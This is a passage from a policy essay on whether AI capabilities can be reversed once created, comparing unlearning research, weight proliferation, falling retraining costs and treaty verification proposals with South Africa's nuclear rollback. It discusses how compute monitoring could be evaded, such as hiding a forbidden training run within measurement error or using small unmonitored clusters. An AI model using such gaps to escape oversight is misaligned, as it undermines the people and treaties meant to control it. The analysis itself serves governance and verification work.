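Unlearned knowledge often comes back. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, applied several unlearning techniques and then trained the models a little further. The models recovered 88% of their original accuracy on questions about facts that the further training had not included. The techniques had evidently made most of the information harder to reach without removing it from the weights.

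Two experiments from 2025 had better results, but both had drawbacks. In one, described in *Distillation Robustifies Unlearning*, Lee, Foote and colleagues suppressed some of a model's knowledge, then trained a new model to imitate it. In tests on simple language and arithmetic tasks, the new model resisted relearning as well as one that had never seen the unwanted data. The process took 60% to 80% of the computing needed to train a model from scratch.

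In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien, Casper and colleagues filtered text about biological threats out of the training data, then trained models with 6.9 billion weights from scratch on the rest. The models withstood further training on up to 300 million tokens (words or parts of words) of text about biological threats, more than ten times as much as earlier safeguards could resist. The models could still use dangerous information if a user supplied it. The method is promising for new models, but it prevents a capability instead of reversing one, and South Africa would have had to take the equivalent step in the 1960s.

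Neither approach affects copies of the old model. A developer can publish a cleaned version and keep the original, just as Armscor's staff rewrote some of their technical papers without the classified parts.

### Why nobody can recall released weights

Once a developer publishes a model's weights, anyone can download them. The developer can withdraw its own copy and change the licence, but people who already have the weights can keep using and sharing them. By contrast, a company that offers a model only through its own website can switch off the service.

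Barnett considers an intermediate case, in which a developer shares weights with a limited group or a thief takes them. The authorities might then find the people involved and stop the files from spreading further, but they would struggle to verify that nobody had made another copy. If thousands of people had downloaded a published model, the authorities could not contain it this way. Governments could still try to control the chips that run it, but any system designed to watch large data centres would probably miss a model that runs on a few chips.

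The spread of AI model weights is partly comparable to the smuggling network that supplied Libya. Khan's drawings passed through several countries, and nobody can be sure who still has copies. But Tradefin needed a factory and years of work to turn those drawings into equipment, which gave the authorities something to find. Someone with a copy of a model's weights needs only to rent or buy a few chips to run it, which leaves the authorities much less to find.

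### How cheaply a deleted model could return

Suppose a government really did delete every copy of a model. A developer could still train another with the same abilities, and this becomes cheaper every year because better methods and data reduce the computing needed. If that requirement halves every *h* months, the share still needed after *t* months is:

share = (1/2)^(*t* / *h*)

*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* quotes an earlier estimate from Epoch AI that the computing needed for a fixed level of performance halved about every eight months. At that rate, there would be 4.5 halvings in three years, so retraining a model to the same performance would take about 1/23 of the original computing. A model that had needed 23,000 chips would then need about 1,000 of the same chips for the same length of time.

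More recent estimates mostly show faster progress. Epoch AI's *The least understood driver of AI progress* gives a best guess that the compute needed for a given capability falls tenfold each year, or halves about every 3.6 months, with an 80% chance that the yearly figure is between two and fifty. MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* (2025) estimates how fast later developers can match an existing capability, which is what rebuilding a deleted model would involve. Its analysis of models from 2023 to 2025 gives a yearly reduction of 16 to 60 times. Its forecast for the following year is about 20 times, with a wider range than Epoch AI's.

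A study from November 2025 points the other way. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) puts the gain at about 2.1 times a year and attributes most of it to a few changes that help more as the amount of computing grows. The effect of these figures over three years is easy to compare:

| Estimate | Yearly reduction | Computing needed after three years |
|---|---|---|
| *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* | 2.1 times | 1/9 |
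| Halving every eight months | 2.8 times | 1/23 |
| Epoch AI, best guess | 10 times | 1/1,000 |
| Epoch AI, 80% range | 2 to 50 times | 1/8 to 1/125,000 |
| MIRI, expected rate | 20 times | 1/8,000 |

Epoch AI's best guess is the most reasonable replacement for the eight-month figure, because it covers all stages of training and includes a range that reflects its uncertainty. Researchers have little good data on how much computing developers use, so the range matters more than the central estimate. Even at the slow end of the range, the computing needed for a given capability would fall to an eighth in three years.

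Chips are also getting cheaper for the performance they deliver. Epoch AI calculates that a dollar spent on AI chips has bought 49% more performance each year since 2023. At that rate, the price of a given amount of computing falls to about 30% of its starting level in three years. If both trends continued, the dollar cost would fall over the same period to about 1/75 of its starting level with the eight-month halving, or 1/3,300 with the tenfold rate.

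In November 2026, OpenAI published figures that suggest progress has sped up further. The figures are for loss, which is lower when a model predicts unfamiliar text more accurately. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, a study for the evaluation group METR, Cotra and Denain (2026) examined OpenAI's results for 13 models on a fixed sample of the company's own code. The loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until early 2026 and by about 0.156 a year after that, roughly seven times as fast.

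This does not mean that the halving time is now seven times shorter, because loss falls both when a developer finds more efficient methods and when it uses more chips, and only more efficient methods make the same model cheaper for someone else to train. gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, a comment on the website LessWrong, suggests that OpenAI had failed to scale up this stage of training for two years, then fixed the problem and applied two years of ordinary research all at once. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, reports a worry that the shape of the curve comes from the way OpenAI measured it, though he doubts this. The figures are a reason to expect retraining costs to keep falling, but they are not enough to calculate a new value for *h*.

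A surviving model can also help rebuild a lost one. Developers often train a new model on the output of an old one, a method called distillation. Epoch AI cites DistilBERT, an early language model that kept 97% of its teacher's capabilities with only 3% of the computing. If one country deleted its best model and another kept a similar one, the first might recover much faster than the trend suggests. South Africa's stored HEU would give a new weapons programme a similar head start.

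All these estimates assume that research continues. If it stopped, the computing needed to rebuild a deleted model would stay about the same, apart from improvements in chips. How hard it is to rebuild the model therefore depends partly on what everyone else is allowed to do after the deletion.

### What the verification proposals would reverse

The most detailed draft treaty is by Scher and colleagues at MIRI. It would ban training any new model with more than 10^24 calculations and require approval and monitoring above 10^22. Some openly available models from 2025 had already used slightly more than the upper limit. The United States and China would lead the agreement, find existing chips and bring them into monitored data centres. Nobody could keep more than the equivalent of 16 H100s anywhere else.

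A rough calculation helps explain the number 16. An H100 can perform about 10^15 calculations a second, and a training run might use 40% of that. At that rate, 16 H100s would need about 18 days to reach the lower limit and almost five years to reach the upper one. A small group could therefore train modest models without permission, but breaking the ban with a single permitted cluster would take years.

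The draft treaty would freeze AI development at roughly its present level and mostly leave existing capabilities in place. People could keep running the models they already had, because Scher and colleagues consider those models safe enough, and existing chips would not be destroyed. A comparable nuclear treaty would let every country keep its enriched uranium but ban new production.

Scher and colleagues did consider an option closer to rollback, in which countries would scrap the chips and the factories that make them. A state that broke the agreement might then need a decade or more to rebuild, whereas it might need very little time if the chips were intact. They chose the milder version because it would preserve the benefits of current AI, and they hoped that good monitoring and a willingness to enforce the rules would make up for the shorter warning. Advocates of a halt thus accepted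 the same compromise as South Africa, which kept its HEU largely because it, too, was valuable.

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working paper from the American research organisation RAND, divides the task of checking such rules into two parts. Inspectors first have to check that a country has described its known uses of AI chips truthfully, and then that it has no hidden uses. The IAEA had to do the same in South Africa, checking that the country's uranium declaration was both correct and complete.

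Baker and colleagues propose six largely separate checks:

- security features inside the chips that record what they do
- devices that read the data passing between chips
- sensors that measure, for example, how much power a data centre uses
- programmes that protect and reward whistleblowers
- interviews with staff
- national intelligence work

The first three would need a lot of development, and people could probably get around them until that was done. The other three could start sooner, but their success would depend on how many people knew about a violation and how loyal those people were.

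Inspectors could use the power sensors to estimate how many calculations a data centre could have performed, then subtract those its operators have declared, much as the IAEA compared the Y-plant's possible output with its declared HEU. Like the IAEA's comparison, this one could miss an amount smaller than its margin of error. Ten thousand H100s running for 90 days at 40% of their capacity would perform about 3 × 10^25 calculations. A forbidden run of 10^24 calculations would be only about 3% of that, so inspectors who could not measure the total to within 3% might miss it.

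Such a balance would cover only chip use. It could show that a data centre had probably not trained an undeclared model last year, but not that someone had deleted a model trained the year before. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (2025) describes devices that could issue a verifiable receipt for each job, recording which data the chips processed and how. These receipts would work well as an operating log, but they would not erase a model either.

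The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, a research group at the University of Oxford, also studied verification in a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues. Like the RAND paper, the report is mainly about whether states can trust each other's statements on AI development. Scher and colleagues cite it among the sources for their plan to monitor chip use.

Confidentiality complicates all these proposals. An inspector who could examine weights and training code closely enough to identify a forbidden model could also steal them. The IAEA faced the same conflict between secrecy and evidence over South Africa's weapon drawings. Baker and colleagues hope that devices both sides have examined can do the checking and report only the result, but most of these devices don't exist yet.

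Barnett describes a cruder option for countries that do not trust any monitoring device. They could switch off or disconnect their AI chips and let inspectors from rival countries confirm that the chips had no power. This would suspend a capability visibly, and it is perhaps the closest these proposals come to a verified rollback. But it would be very expensive, because nobody could use the existing models, and the owner could undo it by reconnecting the cables.

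### The American plans of late 2026

The main American proposals of late 2026 were about the next generation of models. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026), who runs Anthropic, one of the leading AI developers, set out five principles for legislation: risk assessments, testing and auditing, outside evaluators working inside the companies, speed limits to keep AI from fully taking over its own improvement, and slower development overall. None of the five is a demand to withdraw or destroy an existing model.

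Amodei calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable". He argues that authoritarian states must not develop powerful AI first, that the benefits are large, and that developers can build AI safely. He writes that Anthropic would stop if it came to believe otherwise. Stopping would still leave the company's existing weights in place. Amodei heads a company that sells access to AI models, so he has an obvious interest in a plan that lets it keep them.

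OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, proposed that companies agree on common limits based partly on loss. Each company would promise not to cross a limit until it could better understand and monitor its models. Kaplan (2026) responded on 4 December with Anthropic's loss figures in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*. He welcomed shared measures but pointed out that loss depends only on the first stage of training. A developer could make a model much more capable in later stages without changing its loss, so such a limit would not fully restrain even new capabilities.

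Stanton (2026) reports in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* that American legislation on AI has largely stalled, although it may move once the Democrats take control of both houses of Congress in January 2027. President Trump has dismissed calls for regulation and could resist a new law. For now, the FTC's orders against individual companies go further towards removing a capability than any of the plans for the most advanced models.

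### Whether control of chips would be enough

South Africa gives some support to the idea that governments can restrain AI without erasing what people know. For decades after 1990, the country had hundreds of people who knew how to build a bomb, though far fewer than most nuclear states have had. Outsiders still felt fairly safe because inspectors watched the uranium. If chips are the scarce ingredient of advanced AI, lasting control of them might reassure outsiders in the same way, without anyone having to search for hard drives or question retired engineers.

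The chip industry is also easier to watch than many others. A few factories make nearly all the advanced chips, and they depend on a handful of suppliers for machines and memory. Barnett thinks tracking new chips would be much easier than finding those already sold. Sales records would help a lot, whereas South Africa's government refused to let the IAEA ask about foreign suppliers.

The strongest objection is that trained models are easy to copy. Controlling enrichment plants works because each new bomb needs more enriched uranium, which someone has to produce. A developer needs thousands of chips to train a model, but can then run any number of copies on small groups of chips. Controlling the large data centres after that would do little to limit the model's use, just as closing the Y-plant would have done little to limit South Africa's arsenal if HEU could be copied.

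Falling costs are a problem even if nobody has trained the dangerous model yet. Suppose training it takes 10,000 chips today, and inspectors ignore any cluster of 16 or fewer. The requirement has to fall by a factor of 625 before a cluster of that size can do the job in the same time:

years = log(625) / log(yearly reduction)

With a halving every eight months, this takes about 6.2 years. At Epoch AI's tenfold rate, it takes 2.8 years. For a model that needs 100,000 chips, it would take only two years longer at the first rate and one year longer at the second. Better chips, or any method of linking small clusters in different places, would shorten these periods.

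The formula may be too pessimistic, because *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* found that many of the gains appear mainly at large scale. In one of its comparisons, which Epoch AI describes, a modern design was 6.3 times as efficient as an older one with a small amount of computing, and 26 times as efficient with thirty times that amount. Someone restricted to 16 chips would therefore benefit less from such advances than a big company. But these experiments used far less computing than real models do, so they are weak evidence on which to base a treaty that has to last for decades.

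Scher and colleagues try to solve the problem by also banning research that makes general AI more capable or undermines the monitoring. They would check compliance through interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence. They admit that banning research is usually a bad idea, but their draft includes a ban, so it doesn't support the claim that chip control is enough. The draft would leave existing knowledge alone but would have to stop people from adding to it, and South Africa's dismantlement gives little guidance on how to do that. The country's 1993 law against weapons work did not prevent Wisser's export to Pakistan two years later.

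The comparison with enrichment is useful for a model that nobody has trained yet. Governments could probably delay it for several years by controlling chips, and perhaps for longer if they also slowed research. Armscor's drawings are a better comparison for a model that already exists, since a government could do little more than destroy the copies it knew about and watch the chips that might run others. The difference between the two cases will be smaller for some models, which will be too weak for anyone to bother with or too large to run on small clusters.

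Agreements can also end. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* notes that Russia suspended its participation in a successor to START before the treaty expired. If an AI agreement left a country's chips and weights intact, the country could withdraw and resume training almost at once, without spending years rebuilding a plant. Its rivals would know this from the beginning.

South Africa was also an unusually easy case, because its government cooperated and wanted the inspectors to believe it. Even so, the IAEA took nineteen years to reach the broader conclusion. Baker and colleagues set a much harder test, since their checks would have to work against a state determined to hide its activities.

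South Africa could offer its plant records, the uranium metal and the tails left over from enrichment as evidence, but even a cooperative government may have no way to prove that it has deleted a dangerous model's weights. Barnett therefore recommends that once a developer has trained such a model, other governments should at least monitor the chips that could run it, even if the developer reports that it has destroyed every copy.
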